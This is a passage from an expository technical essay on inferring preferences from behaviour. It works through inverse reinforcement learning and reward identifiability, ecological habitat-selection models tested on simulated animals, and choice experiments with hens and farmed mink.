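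There are two ways to explain the randomness. The agent may value variety for its own sake, in which case the reward includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices. Or, as economists usually assume, the agent may always take the best action after counting small gains and losses that the analyst cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two accounts lead to the same equations when the scale of these hidden gains and losses matches the size of the bonus. In that case, an analyst could not distinguish the accounts from states and actions alone, however long the record.

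Both rooms lead straight back to the hub, H, so the Q-values of the two moves from H differ only by r(A) − r(B). The odds of choosing A are therefore exp(r(A) − r(B)). The observed odds are 4, so r(A) − r(B) is ln 4, or about 1.39. The hub's own reward adds the same amount to both options and cancels, so the model would predict the same visit log whether that reward were −100 or 100.

### Matching feature counts

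With more states and features, the analyst finds the weights by gradient ascent, adjusting them repeatedly in the direction that makes the behaviour more likely. For a linear reward, that direction is

demonstrated feature counts − predicted feature counts.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives this by differentiating V. The slope of V with respect to a weight is the amount of that feature the agent collects now, plus the discounted slope at the next state, averaged over what the agent might do. Expanding this over all later steps gives the total amount of the feature the agent can expect to collect. The analyst can raise the likelihood by increasing the weight when the model's total is too low and reducing it when the total is too high.

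If all the hub weights start at zero, the model predicts 25% of steps in each room. The gradient is then +0.15 for A, −0.15 for B and 0 for H. The analyst adjusts the weights, solves the soft Bellman equations again and compares the new prediction with the log. The process ends with r(A) at 0.69 and r(B) at −0.69. The weight for H stays at its starting value, so it would have ended at 5 instead of zero if it had started at 5.

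The method's name comes from another way of deriving it. Many policies could reproduce the demonstrated feature counts, and Ziebart's principle is to choose the most random one because it adds the fewest assumptions. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as equivalent to choosing the weights by maximum likelihood. Most versions discount later visits, but *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) matches long-run averages, which suits shares of time like those in the hub log.

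Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching visit counts and fitting the agent's choices are equivalent with unlimited data or when each action has only one possible outcome, but can give different answers in a short log with chance events. For example, if a faulty lift happens to take someone to the third floor unusually often, that floor's count goes up even though the person never chose it. They also show that the count-matching problem is convex, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a poor local solution, whereas the problem of fitting the choices may not be convex.

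Some versions of the method instead give each whole path a probability proportional to exp(total reward), multiplied by the probability of the chance events along the way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, object that this treats the agent as myopic, because it amounts to choosing each action in proportion to exp(r) with no regard for the future. The objection is too strong for a maze with deterministic moves, a fixed end and no discounting. In such a maze, the agent looks ahead at every step, but multiplying its soft choice probabilities along a path cancels the intermediate values, leaving only the total reward and a constant. If moves are random or rewards are discounted, the values no longer cancel, and the soft Bellman equations are the safer way to state the model.

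### How the transitions correct for availability

The gradient of a resource selection function's log-likelihood has the same form. It is the average features of the used locations minus the average that the model predicts. When the coefficients are zero, the predicted average is the average over the available ground. In inverse reinforcement learning, the prediction comes from simulating an agent moving through the transitions. The 50% of time spent at the hub is not evidence of reward there, because every possible policy spends half its time at the hub.

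This correction is more thorough than scattering random points over a map, because it allows for distance, barriers and dead ends several moves away. But the analyst still has to decide what to count as an action, and that choice affects the inferred preference. Suppose room A has three doors back to the hub, room B has one, and the analyst lists each door as a separate action. An agent with an entropy bonus and no other reward would prefer A because it will have more options there. With γ = 0.9, the equations predict that it goes to A with odds of 3 to the power 0.9, or about 73% of the time. An analyst who treats the three doors as one exit would read the same behaviour as a preference for A of about 0.99. The list of actions defines what is available to the agent, and it has the same subjectivity that Calenge noted in habitat studies.

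### When the transitions are wrong

Suppose the agent has no preference between A and B, but the door from H to B is open only 40% of the time. The agent chooses at random when the door is open and goes to A when it is shut. It therefore enters B on 20% of its trips, and its log again has 50% of steps in H, 40% in A and 10% in B.

An analyst who knows about the door would include its state in the model, find that the agent chose B half the time when the door was open, and infer no preference between the rooms. An analyst who thinks the door is always open would infer a preference of ln 4 for A. The second model fits the visits perfectly, and a longer log would make the analyst more confident in it. Propping the door open would reveal the mistake, because the model would still predict that 20% of trips go to B, while the actual share would be 50%.

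In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of methods for studying travel, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a flexible reward can absorb the effects of unavailable alternatives, observation errors, congestion and biases in who was recorded. They conclude that "matching observed paths is not the same as recovering preferences". A better fit does not prevent this, because a more flexible reward can more easily absorb whatever the transitions leave out.

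Analysts often have to estimate the transitions from data as well, and Kang describes how errors in those estimates spread. Some methods solve the soft Bellman equations for each candidate reward, so an error in the transitions affects every value they compute. Others estimate the choice probabilities first and then simulate the future, which carries the error through roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. That is about 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99, so analysts need more accurate transition estimates when the agent is more far-sighted.

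### Long visits

Now let each visit to B last eight steps, while a visit to A still lasts one. For every five visits to the hub, the agent makes four to A and one to B, for a total of 17 steps. It spends 29% of its time in the hub, 24% in A and 47% in B. The agent spends twice as much time in B as in A but visits it a quarter as often, so ranking the rooms by log time puts B ahead by ln 2, or 0.69, while ranking them by log visits puts A ahead by ln 4, or 1.39.

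What this implies about preference depends on whether the agent could leave. If it could, it chose to stay in seven of its eight decisions in B, which is evidence in favour of B. If the door locks for eight steps after the agent enters, the length of the visit is no evidence of what the agent wants once inside, though it may well affect the agent's decision to go in.

With a locked door, even the choice at the hub no longer settles which room is better per step. Let the rewards now be per step, and let ρ be the agent's long-run average reward per step, including its entropy bonus. Going to B gives up seven more steps of that average than going to A. The log odds at the hub are then

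r(A) − 8r(B) + 7ρ = ln 4.

The hub's reward affects the estimate again, through ρ. If a step in the hub is worth the same as a step in A, the model gives B a reward 0.08 lower than A's, but if a hub step is worth 1 more, B's reward is 0.36 higher than A's. B's reward is higher in the second case because an agent that gives up eight steps near an attractive hub, even on one trip in five, must be getting something from B. Both solutions fit the log equally well, so we can't tell from it which room the agent would prefer if visits were equally long.

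### Linearly solvable control

In the calculations so far, the agent chooses among listed actions. In 2009 Emanuel Todorov proposed a version in which the agent chooses the probabilities of its next position. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement* (Schafer, Wikle and Hooten, 2020) uses this version to study groups of animals. The model starts with *passive dynamics*, the probabilities that would govern the agent's movement if no place were better than another. The agent can change these probabilities, but it incurs a penalty that grows with the size of the change. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

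Schafer and colleagues write the solution in terms of future costs. With value as the negative of future cost, and φ for the passive dynamics, the best policy is

p(B | A) = φ(B | A) exp(γV(B)) / Σ φ(z | A) exp(γV(z)),

where the sum covers every place z that the agent could reach from A. Todorov's version is called linearly solvable because exp(V) obeys a linear equation, which a computer can solve quickly.

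This is the formula for a step selection function, with the passive dynamics as the movement kernel and exp(γV(B)) as the selection weight w(B). Comparing the two formulas shows that if an animal plans in this way and the ecologist has the right kernel, the logarithm of the selection weight measures discounted value, not reward.

A mere corridor can then look attractive. Suppose a bison faces two strips of plantation with nothing to eat in either. They differ only in that one leads to a meadow worth 2 and the other to more plantation worth 0. Without discounting, the strips have values of 2 and 0, and the bison takes the first with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. A step selection analysis would give that strip a coefficient of 2 relative to the other. Fencing off the meadow would reduce the coefficient to 0 without changing the plantation or the bison's tastes. A planning animal with fixed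 tastes can therefore show a functional response.

The model also suggests how to undo the effect. In the version with no discounting and no end point, rearranging Schafer and colleagues' equation for the immediate cost and writing it with the ecologists' symbols gives

reward(A) = log w(A) − log K(A) + constant.

K(A) is again the average selection weight within reach of A. For the strip that leads to the meadow, w and K are both e², so the reward is correctly 0. Long-run use is proportional to w(A) × K(A) when the kernel is symmetric. Good surroundings therefore raise the use of a place, but for a given selection weight they lower the reward needed to explain it. Recovering the reward from visits requires removing this effect of the surroundings.

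This correction is also a derivation, and it assumes that the animal knows the landscape and plans far ahead, and that the ecologist has accurate weights for all the places the animal could reach. The usual form w = exp(b·x) makes the weight depend only on local features, so it can only give an average value for a habitat such as plantation, even though some plantations lead to meadows and others do not.

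Schafer and colleagues tested their method on 200 simulated agents that tried to move in the same direction as their neighbours for 100 time steps. Every agent heading more than 25° off course received the same immediate penalty, but agents further off course had a larger expected future penalty because they took longer to turn back. The method recovered these relative future penalties, with more uncertainty for headings that few agents took. They then applied the method to captive guppies.

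Schafer and colleagues also cite a 2010 result that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning is the special case of the linearly solvable approach with uniform passive dynamics. The two methods can still differ when places have different numbers of exits. With no rewards, a linearly solvable agent follows its passive dynamics exactly, so extra exits do not make a place more attractive unless the analyst builds that effect into φ.

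Training language models on a reward often leads to the same formula. Developers commonly reward a model while penalising it, again by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for departing from a reference policy, usually the model before this training. The best policy gives a response y a probability proportional to p_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), where β sets the size of the penalty. This too is a derivation, though Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour similarly write their optimal policy relative to a reference measure over actions. The reference model determines what is available. If it opened 90% of its answers with a compliment and the trained model does so in 60%, the odds have fallen from 9 to 1.5. The trained model still usually opens with a compliment, but the implied score for these openings is β ln 6 lower than for other openings. That score is a value, because it includes whatever the rest of the answer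 earns.

### What unlimited data would leave open

Even with a correct transition model and unlimited data, several rewards can explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why this happens even when the agent always acts optimally. A constant reward makes every behaviour optimal, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, and the same policy can be optimal under two quite different rewards.

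The soft model removes the first problem because it makes a definite prediction for a constant reward. The second becomes a question of units. If λ is the size of the randomness, the policy depends only on reward divided by λ, so the 1.39 for the two rooms is the difference in reward divided by the agent's own noise. An agent with the same tastes and half the noise would choose A with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time, and would look as if it cared twice as much. Comparing the strength of preferences between agents therefore requires an assumption about how consistent each agent is.

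The third problem remains, and Cao and colleagues describe exactly how large it is. Suppose the analyst knows the policy, the transitions, γ and λ perfectly, and the policy gives every action some chance. Then for any value function v that the analyst cares to invent, exactly one reward produces both that value function and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = λ log p(a | s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)].

With n states and k actions in each, there are nk rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. Kang traces the equivalent result in economics to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar.

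Any two of these rewards differ by Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)] for some function Φ of the state. Adding such a term is called *potential shaping*. It adds Φ of the current state to the reward and subtracts the discounted expected Φ of the next state. Each subtraction cancels the next addition on average, so the agent has no reason to change its behaviour. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity with an agent that moves from A to B. The agent may like B or dislike A, and the move alone does not show which.

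Economists usually recover a unique reward function by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In John Rust's study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, which has a known price. Once that reward is fixed, the policy, transitions and discount factor determine all the others. For an animal such as a bison, it is hard to think of an action whose reward is known in this way.

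### Rewards that depend only on the place

Assuming that the reward depends on the state and not on the action also narrows the possibilities. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either of them in one step from the same starting point, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues prove that if every move has only one possible outcome, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. The same holds when outcomes are uncertain if the agent has enough different actions to control where it goes.

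The hub fails this test. A and B are linked because the agent can reach both from H, but nothing links H to either room. The hub's reward is therefore not identifiable, though the comparison between the rooms is.

Letting the agent stay in A would fix this, because from A it could then reach either A or H. Suppose it still chooses A on 80% of its departures from H, stays in A half the time, and has a γ of 0.9. The soft Bellman equations now have one solution, up to a constant, in which the reward for arriving in A is 0.76 higher than for B and 0.42 lower than for H. The agent spends 57% of its steps in A and 36% in H, even though H has the highest reward. Being in A has a higher value than being in H, because an agent in H must choose between A and the unrewarding B. Since the agent still leaves A half the time, the reward for arriving in H must be higher than for arriving in A.

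Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method, relies on the same assumption. It trains a classifier to tell recorded moves from moves generated by the current policy. The log odds from an ideal classifier estimate a ratio of densities, as in the regression of used against available points, with the generated moves serving as the available sample. The method then tries to split this score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that the split recovers the reward, up to a constant, if the reward depends only on the state, moves have deterministic outcomes, all the states are linked, and training reaches its exact optimum. If the reward can depend on the action, the full shaping ambiguity remains.

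These results require the reward to depend only on the place. A slope that tires a bison only on the way up breaks this assumption. The analyst can sometimes detect the violation, because many policies are inconsistent with every state-only reward, as Cao and colleagues show.

### Places the agent never visits

An agent's behaviour contains no information about the rewards in places it cannot reach, but it can contain information about reachable places that the agent avoids. Suppose the hub also has a door to room C, and in 100 departures the agent never uses it. The chance of choosing C is then probably below 3%. If C also leads straight back to H, its reward is at least 3.3 lower than that of A, which the agent chooses 80% of the time. This holds only if the agent knew about the door and could open it. Otherwise, the log contains no information about C's reward, and treating the absence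 of visits as dislike repeats the error of false avoidance.

Records from other agents can help, even if those agents do the task poorly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, note that maximum likelihood tends to assign higher rewards to frequently visited state–action pairs, even when the visits were mistakes. They instead keep every reward under which each demonstrator falls short of the optimum by no more than a stated amount. They prove that a new demonstrator rules out some of these rewards if it spends enough time on state–action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited. Specifically, the share of its time spent on new pairs, divided by the number of pairs already visited, must exceed its stated shortfall. The proof assumes that the stated shortfalls are correct, which may be hard to check unless the demonstration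 was arranged for the purpose.

### Several environments

A change in the transitions can separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues show that if two agents have the same reward but their transitions or discount factors differ enough, at most one reward, up to a constant, is consistent with both policies. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second gives the same new reward. Both policies are then consistent with the new reward as well as the original.

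The hub shows both the benefit and the failure. Suppose an agent might like entering A or might like what happens as it leaves. One agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, goes to A on 80% of its trips. Another with the same tastes and a discount factor of 0.5 does so on 70%. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.85, so

entering + 0.9 × leaving = 1.39

entering + 0.5 × leaving = 0.85,

where each term is the advantage of A over B. The solution is about 0.17 for entering and 1.35 for leaving. Most of A's attraction comes one step later, which neither agent's log could have shown alone. But the hub's reward is still unidentifiable, since both agents spend every second step there whatever they want. Finding it would take a change in the transitions, such as letting the agent stay in A.

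The solution is also sensitive to error. Because the two discount factors differ by only 0.4, it multiplies any error in the difference between the log odds by 2.5. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.85, it would multiply the error by 20. Cao and colleagues note more generally that two environments may satisfy the theorem's conditions and still be too similar to be useful with a finite log.

The discount factors also have to be right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) tried a range of discount factors in a toy problem with two expert policies. For every pair of values, some reward reproduced both policies exactly, but about 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

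The obvious way for ecologists to get several environments is to follow the same kind of animal in landscapes with different barriers and layouts, as the refugee species paper proposed for bison. The theorem then applies only if the animals want the same things in each place. Herds that have learned different habits, or differ in hunger or fear, would break that condition, and the analyst would wrongly explain their different behaviour by a common reward.

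When no such data exist, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) suggests keeping the whole set of possible rewards and judging a decision by its worst result across that set. Most existing methods pick one reward from the set arbitrarily and proceed as if it were true. This does no harm when predicting trips from the original hub, since any reward in the set will do. But if someone puts a bench in the hub and lets the agent stay there, the prediction depends entirely on which reward was picked: with a high enough reward for H the agent would hardly ever leave, and with a low enough one it would hardly ever sit down.

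## Simulated animals with known preferences

*An introduction to statistical models used to characterize species-habitat associations* (2024) fitted three kinds of model to the track of one ringed seal. The resource selection function indicated that the seal selected areas with a high diversity of prey, while the step selection functions showed no clear relationship with prey diversity. A hidden Markov model, which sorts a track into types of behaviour such as fast and slow movement, showed a positive relationship when the seal was moving slowly. The models also identified different areas as important. The seal's true preferences are unknown, so we can't tell which model came closest to them.

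A researcher can program a simulated animal with a known preference, let it move, and analyse its track as if it had come from a tracking collar. The researcher can compare each estimated preference with the true value and change one thing at a time, such as how patchy the habitat is.

### A true selection strength of 1

Avgar and colleagues tested eleven models this way when they introduced integrated step selection. Their simulated animal moved on a map of 11,600 hexagonal cells. The map's edges were joined so that the animal never met a border. Each cell had a habitat quality h, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. At every time step the animal either stayed, with a weight of exp(ωh), or moved to one of the six neighbouring cells, each with a weight of exp(ωh)/6, where h is the quality of the cell it would occupy. The true selection strength ω was 1, so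 an extra unit of quality made a cell 2.7 times as attractive. If all the cells had been equally good, the animal would have stayed put half the time.

Avgar and colleagues simulated habitats with five levels of clustering. At the lowest, each cell's quality was independent of its neighbours', and at the highest, a single good patch covered about half the map. They simulated 1,000 tracks at each level, each on a new landscape. They kept only every hundredth position, because real collars record much less often than animals decide where to go. One of the eleven models was a resource selection function, three were conventional step selection functions, and seven were integrated step selection functions.

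None of the estimates recovered the true value of 1. The resource selection estimate was about 1.6 without clustering and rose to about 2 in the most clustered landscapes. The step selection estimates were closer and varied less between runs, but were still well above 1. Adding step length to the model is meant to reduce bias, but it raised these estimates slightly.

The resource selection results follow from the rule that long-run use is proportional to w × K. In large patches this doubles the coefficient, as it did for the animal taking short steps among large meadows. Without clustering, the average exp(h) of a cell's six neighbours is about 1.65 however good the cell is, and K is proportional to that average plus the cell's own exp(h). Use is then proportional to exp(h)(exp(h) + 1.65), whose logarithm rises by about 1.4 per unit of h around an average cell and about 1.6 around a cell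 one unit better. Even without clustering, the coefficient stays above 1 because the animal's own cell is always among its options.

Avgar and colleagues therefore describe these estimates as measuring the pattern of use at the scale of the recorded positions, which differs from the strength of each choice, and don't call them biased. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict where animals will be. The resource selection function was furthest from the true preference, but its maps of long-run use were slightly better than those from the integrated models that included the habitat at the end of each step. On a scale where 1 is a perfect map and 0.37 is no better than assuming uniform use, the resource selection function scored between 0.98 and 0.99, and the integrated models scored between 0.84 and 0.98.

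It had an advantage because Avgar and colleagues specified exactly which cells were available, which analysts of real animals seldom know. It also did badly over short periods. When the animals had only recently set out from the best cell on the map, its score fell to 0.69 in the unclustered landscape, while those integrated models scored at least 0.89 at every level of clustering.

Avgar and colleagues fitted both kinds of model in an unclustered landscape and applied them to a highly clustered one, and vice versa. The models still predicted use fairly well. But all the landscapes had the same overall mix of good and bad cells, so this did not test what happens when a habitat becomes rarer.

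One common version of step selection wrongly indicated that the animal avoided crossing good habitat. The model included both the habitat at the end of each step and the average habitat along it. In landscapes with little clustering, the coefficient for habitat along the step was negative because the animal tended to stop in good cells, so few of its recorded steps crossed good habitat and ended elsewhere.

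In a separate test, Avgar and colleagues generated tracks from the integrated model itself and kept every position. The estimates of selection were correct on average for true strengths of 0, 1 and 2, and using more than about 400 positions made them little more precise. Some estimates of the movement parameters were wrong by as much as ten times the true value. This test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it does not isolate the effect of discarding positions, because the animals also followed a different movement rule from those in the other test.

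### The time between recorded positions

To isolate that effect, suppose an animal lives on a ring of four cells, two meadow cells followed by two forest cells. If it had no preference, each minute it would stay put with probability one half and move to each neighbouring cell with probability one quarter. With a true coefficient of 1 for meadow, it spends 81% of its time there, compared with 50% if it had no preference.

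Suppose the analyst knows the animal's movement kernel perfectly and can work out where it would be after any number of minutes without a preference. The step selection coefficient still depends on how often the collar reports:

| Time between positions | Estimated coefficient for meadow |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 |
| 2 minutes | about 1.2 |
| 3 minutes | about 1.3 |
| Several hours | about 1.5 |

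When an animal's position is recorded every minute, each step is one choice, but with longer gaps each step combines several. An animal that has reached the meadow has then had several chances to decide to stay. After several hours its position no longer depends on where it started, so the step selection coefficient equals the one a resource selection function would give. This probably explains why the step selection estimates in the Avgar simulations fell between the true value and the resource selection estimates.

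Long gaps between recorded locations also hide an animal's detours. Avgar and colleagues found that the integrated models slightly underestimated how far an animal would travel if habitat did not matter, though the error was negligible in clustered landscapes.

They advise recording positions at regular and fairly short intervals. The intervals should not be too short, because GPS collars are typically wrong by 20 to 30 metres. If an animal moves less than that between positions, much of its apparent movement is error.

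### Birds that return to a nest

An animal with a nest or den has to keep returning to it, whether or not it prefers the habitat it crosses on the way. Suppose a bird nests on a small island, flies straight out in a random direction to fish 20 kilometres away, and then flies straight back at the same speed. It spends a quarter of its flying time within 5 kilometres of the nest, but that area is only a sixteenth of the circle it ranges over, so its ratio of use to availability there is 4. If the water around the island is shallow, the bird seems to select shallow water, although it only flies over it. Even if the bird spends half of each trip fishing at the far end, the ratio is still 2.

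Including distance from the nest in the model helps if there is shallow water both near and far. If all the shallow water is near the nest, a preference for shallow water and the need to return to the nest predict the same pattern of use, and more data will not separate them. A model that compares each step with other places the bird could have reached does better, because it takes the bird's current position as given. The bird enters the shallow water once on the way home and leaves it once on the way out, so the apparent selection and avoidance roughly cancel over complete trips. *Accounting for central place foraging constraints in habitat selection studies* (Benhamou and Courbin, 2023) also addresses this problem.

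Couto and colleagues simulated 1,000 seabirds, modelled on black-legged kittiwakes, that made 25 trips each from a colony in the middle of a 50-kilometre square. Good and bad habitat alternated in a chequerboard of squares 2.5 kilometres wide. A bird flew out, searched, foraged and flew home, and the habitat influenced both where it moved and when it switched activities. For comparison, they also simulated birds that wandered freely for six hours with no journey home. They varied the true selection coefficient from 0 to 1.5 and fitted each model to 50 birds, about as many as a real study might track.

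*Modelling Approaches*, an appendix to their guide, gives the results for nest-bound birds in a scenario whose label implies a true coefficient of 1.

| Model | What it treats as available | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson regression on grid cells | The whole area, allowing for distance from the colony | 1.28 |
| Poisson point process | The same | 1.41 |
| Poisson point process, a tenth of the locations | The same | 1.42 |
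| Cox process, a tenth of the locations | The same, plus a smooth surface for unexplained clustering | 1.42 |
| Time-averaged movement model | Places the birds could have reached over the whole record | 1.27 or 1.28 |
| Step-by-step movement model | Places within reach of the last position | 1.05 or 1.06 |

Only the step-by-step models came close to the known preference. The point process used all the locations and had a standard error of 0.008, so its 95% confidence interval ran from about 1.40 to 1.43. Discarding nine tenths of the locations, a common remedy for their dependence on each other, tripled the standard error but barely changed the estimate. Thinning a track makes the stated uncertainty more realistic, but it doesn't account for which places the bird could reach.

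The time-averaged models gave almost exactly the same estimate as the grid regression, which does not model movement, so their apparent partial success seems to owe little to averaging over time. All three models count locations in 500-metre cells and give each cell the habitat at its centre. This probably blurs the edges between the squares, which would explain why their estimates are lower than the point process's 1.41. Averaging over time produces a smooth hump of availability around the colony. On a chequerboard, there is about as much good habitat as bad at most distances from the colony, so the hump cannot account for the birds' heavier use of the good squares.

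For the same reason, the simple geometry of the island example cannot explain much of the excess here. Some of it probably has the same cause as in the Avgar simulations, since a bird taking short steps inside a large good square repeatedly chooses to stay there. Some may come from birds moving more slowly while they forage. Both would also affect birds without a nest, which is why the comparison with free-ranging birds matters. In *Modelling wildlife habitat selection from tracking data*, the October 2026 revision of the guide, Bouchet, Couto and colleagues conclude that commuting can make habitats that birds merely encounter on the way seem more important than they are.

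The step-by-step models did well even though their movement kernels were much simpler than the birds' behaviour. One assumed purely random movement, and the other added a pull towards the colony. This is encouraging for studies of real animals, where the kernel is always partly wrong.

However, the researchers had to adjust the random-movement kernel. With distances in metres, it was too narrow for the 500-metre grid, so they switched to kilometres and kept the same formula. The appendix describes this as affecting only the numerical evaluation, but it makes the kernel a thousand times wider and so changes which places count as available. It is somewhat reassuring that the kernel with a pull towards the colony, whose parameters came from the tracks, gave nearly the same answer. With real birds, there would be no true value to check such a choice against.

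### Trout that compete for the same cells

The simulations described so far gave each animal a habitat preference and no competitors. In *What can habitat preference models tell us?*, Railsback, Stauffer and Harvey (2003) simulated trout competing for food in a stream divided into cells. Each fish chose the cell that maximised its potential fitness, which depended on its growth rate and risk of death there. The researchers also knew each cell's intrinsic quality, meaning the potential fitness a trout would have there without competitors.

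Density was a poor guide to quality because the best cells often did not hold the most fish. Cells with high fitness potential and few fish were common for trout of every age, and density was not proportional to fitness potential. Railsback and colleagues found the same weak relationship whether fish were abundant or scarce, and in both good and poor streams.

Competition can produce this result even if every trout chooses perfectly. Suppose cell A would give a lone trout a fitness of 0.9 but has so little food that a second fish would reduce fitness to 0.45 for both. Cell B has food for ten fish and gives each a fitness of 0.6. The first trout takes A, and the next nine do better in B. An ecologist who counted one fish in A and nine in B would rank B much higher, even though the nine prefer A and any of them would move there if the fish in it disappeared.

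Good cells can also be empty because there are too few fish to fill them. If three trout live in a stream with twenty cells like A, at least seventeen of those cells are empty. Average density would still be higher in good cells than in bad ones, but an empty cell would be weak evidence of poor habitat.

Railsback and colleagues then tested whether density could predict population changes, as managers assume when they expect more of a heavily used habitat to mean more animals. They fitted a statistical model of trout density to four habitat variables, changed the flow of the stream, and compared the model's predictions with what happened to the virtual population. At flows close to the original, predicted density partly explained the population's response, except in groups such as juveniles that faced strong competition. For trout in their first year, the model predicted the opposite of what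 happened. When the flow changed a great deal, its predictions were wrong for every age group.

The failure with young trout is probably due to larger fish keeping them out of the best cells. A model fitted to their locations would then give high scores to the places where they ended up, and creating more such places might not help them. *Does Fish Distribution Reflect the Fitness Value of Habitat for Stream Salmonids* (Harvey and Railsback, 2012) reported a similar result for survival, which was related to predicted density near the original flow but not at higher flows. It used the same kind of virtual trout, so this is not independent evidence about rivers.

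### From simulated animals to real ones

A simulation can reveal only errors whose causes have been programmed into it. The simulated seabirds were all identical, had no memory, did not follow each other or fishing boats, and flew in no wind, and the program recorded their positions without error. Couto and colleagues list these simplifications and expect the models to differ less clearly in real data, where habitats change gradually and behaviour is less regular. The gap between 1.41 and 1.05 therefore can't serve as a correction factor for real kittiwakes. Avgar and colleagues also warn that a different movement rule might substantially alter their conclusions.

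The first two simulations rest on a more basic assumption, that their animals have one fixed coefficient for habitat, which applies everywhere and at all times. Real animals may not have one. The virtual trout didn't, because they pursued fitness, and the habitat that best served it depended on the flow and on the other fish.

Researchers can check a simulated animal's goals against real behaviour. Railsback and Harvey (2002), in *Analysis of habitat-selection rules using an individual-based model*, had simulated trout maximise current growth, current survival, or "expected maturity", and examined whether each objective could reproduce six patterns of habitat selection seen in real trout. Such a test can reject an objective that produces the wrong patterns, but it cannot establish that real trout pursue the one that passes, because an untested objective might produce the same six patterns.

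Simulations can also help researchers plan a study. Avgar and colleagues recommend simulating tracks from the intended model beforehand to find out whether the data would be sufficient to estimate its parameters. For the ringed seal, a researcher could simulate one set of seals that seek diverse prey and another that ignore prey diversity, sample both sets of tracks as often as the real tag recorded locations, and fit all three models to each set. If a model's estimates were the same for both sets, it could not be used to determine whether the real seal sought diverse prey.

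## Choice experiments with animals and language models

Researchers cannot program a real animal's preferences, but they can control its options. In the simplest design, an animal stands at a junction with two identical doors at the same distance. This makes the two options equally available and equally easy to reach, as the strict definition of preference requires. The researcher swaps what is behind the doors from trial to trial, so that a habit of turning left is not mistaken for a preference.

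A free choice between options A and B shows which one the animal prefers but is a poor measure of how much, because the odds also depend on how consistently the animal chooses. Researchers can avoid the problem by making the preferred option, A, more expensive, for instance by adding weight to its door, until the animal takes A and B equally often. If c is the cost of pushing the door, the choices are even when

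r(A) − c = r(B).

The effort of pushing the door at that point equals the difference in reward, however erratic the animal's choices are, and the researcher can express that difference as the door's weight in kilograms. Comparing two animals still requires an assumption about their relative effort, because a small animal finds a kilogram harder to push than a large one does.

### Hens that had never been outside

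Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, gave hens continuous access to a commercial battery cage and a large pen, and found no preference between them. Dawkins suggested that the hens may have seen little difference, since both were indoors and the pen mainly added space and wood shavings on the floor. When hens had to choose between a battery cage and an outside run, they clearly preferred the run.

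That choice, Dawkins found, depended strongly on where the hens had lived before. Hens used to living outside chose the run consistently, while hens from battery cages preferred it only after they had got used to it. Someone who tested the battery hens for only one morning could have concluded that they were content with cages. A hen that has never been outside can choose only by what it expects to find there, so its first choices are weak evidence of which place it would prefer once it knew both.

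Dawkins also had hens choose between the run and food or companions to see how much they would give up for the run. *Priorities in the cage size and flooring preferences of domestic hens* (Dawkins, 1981) tested whether hens would give up space for litter. Hens preferred large cages to small ones and litter to wire, but they would enter a cage in which they could hardly turn around if it had litter on the floor. *Preferences of domestic hens for cage size and floor types* (Lagadic and Faure, 1987) also found that hens preferred larger cages and litter, but these hens put space first and gave up little of it for litter. The studies used different methods, and the value of extra space probably depends on how much a hen already has, so neither study's ranking would hold in every cage.

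Prior experience does not always have a visible effect. Faunalytics' *Letting Chickens Be Chickens* describes a similar test with grass and wire floors, in which hens from battery cages and hens kept outside did not differ significantly. The test used only 16 birds, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### Weighted doors

Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, applied the method to a dispute about farming. Wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long and hunt partly in water, while farmed mink live in wire cages about 90 centimetres long. Critics argued that this confinement frustrates the animals, while others pointed to their good health and breeding. Recording where farmed mink spend their time could not settle the dispute, because their cages have no pool for them to use.

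*The welfare of fur-farmed mink* describes an experiment in which each of 16 mink had a farm cage connected to seven compartments. Six compartments each held a different resource: a shallow pool, a second nest, a raised platform, toys, a plastic tunnel, or novel objects such as traffic cones. The seventh was empty, to measure the value of extra space. The researchers put weights of up to 1.25 kilograms on the one-way entrance doors and kept each weight on for seven days.

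They then calculated four measures of value. The reservation price is the highest price a mink paid to reach a compartment. Total expenditure is the price multiplied by the number of visits, added up over the experiment. Elasticity is the slope of visits against price, with both on logarithmic scales. Consumer surplus is the area under the curve of visits against price.

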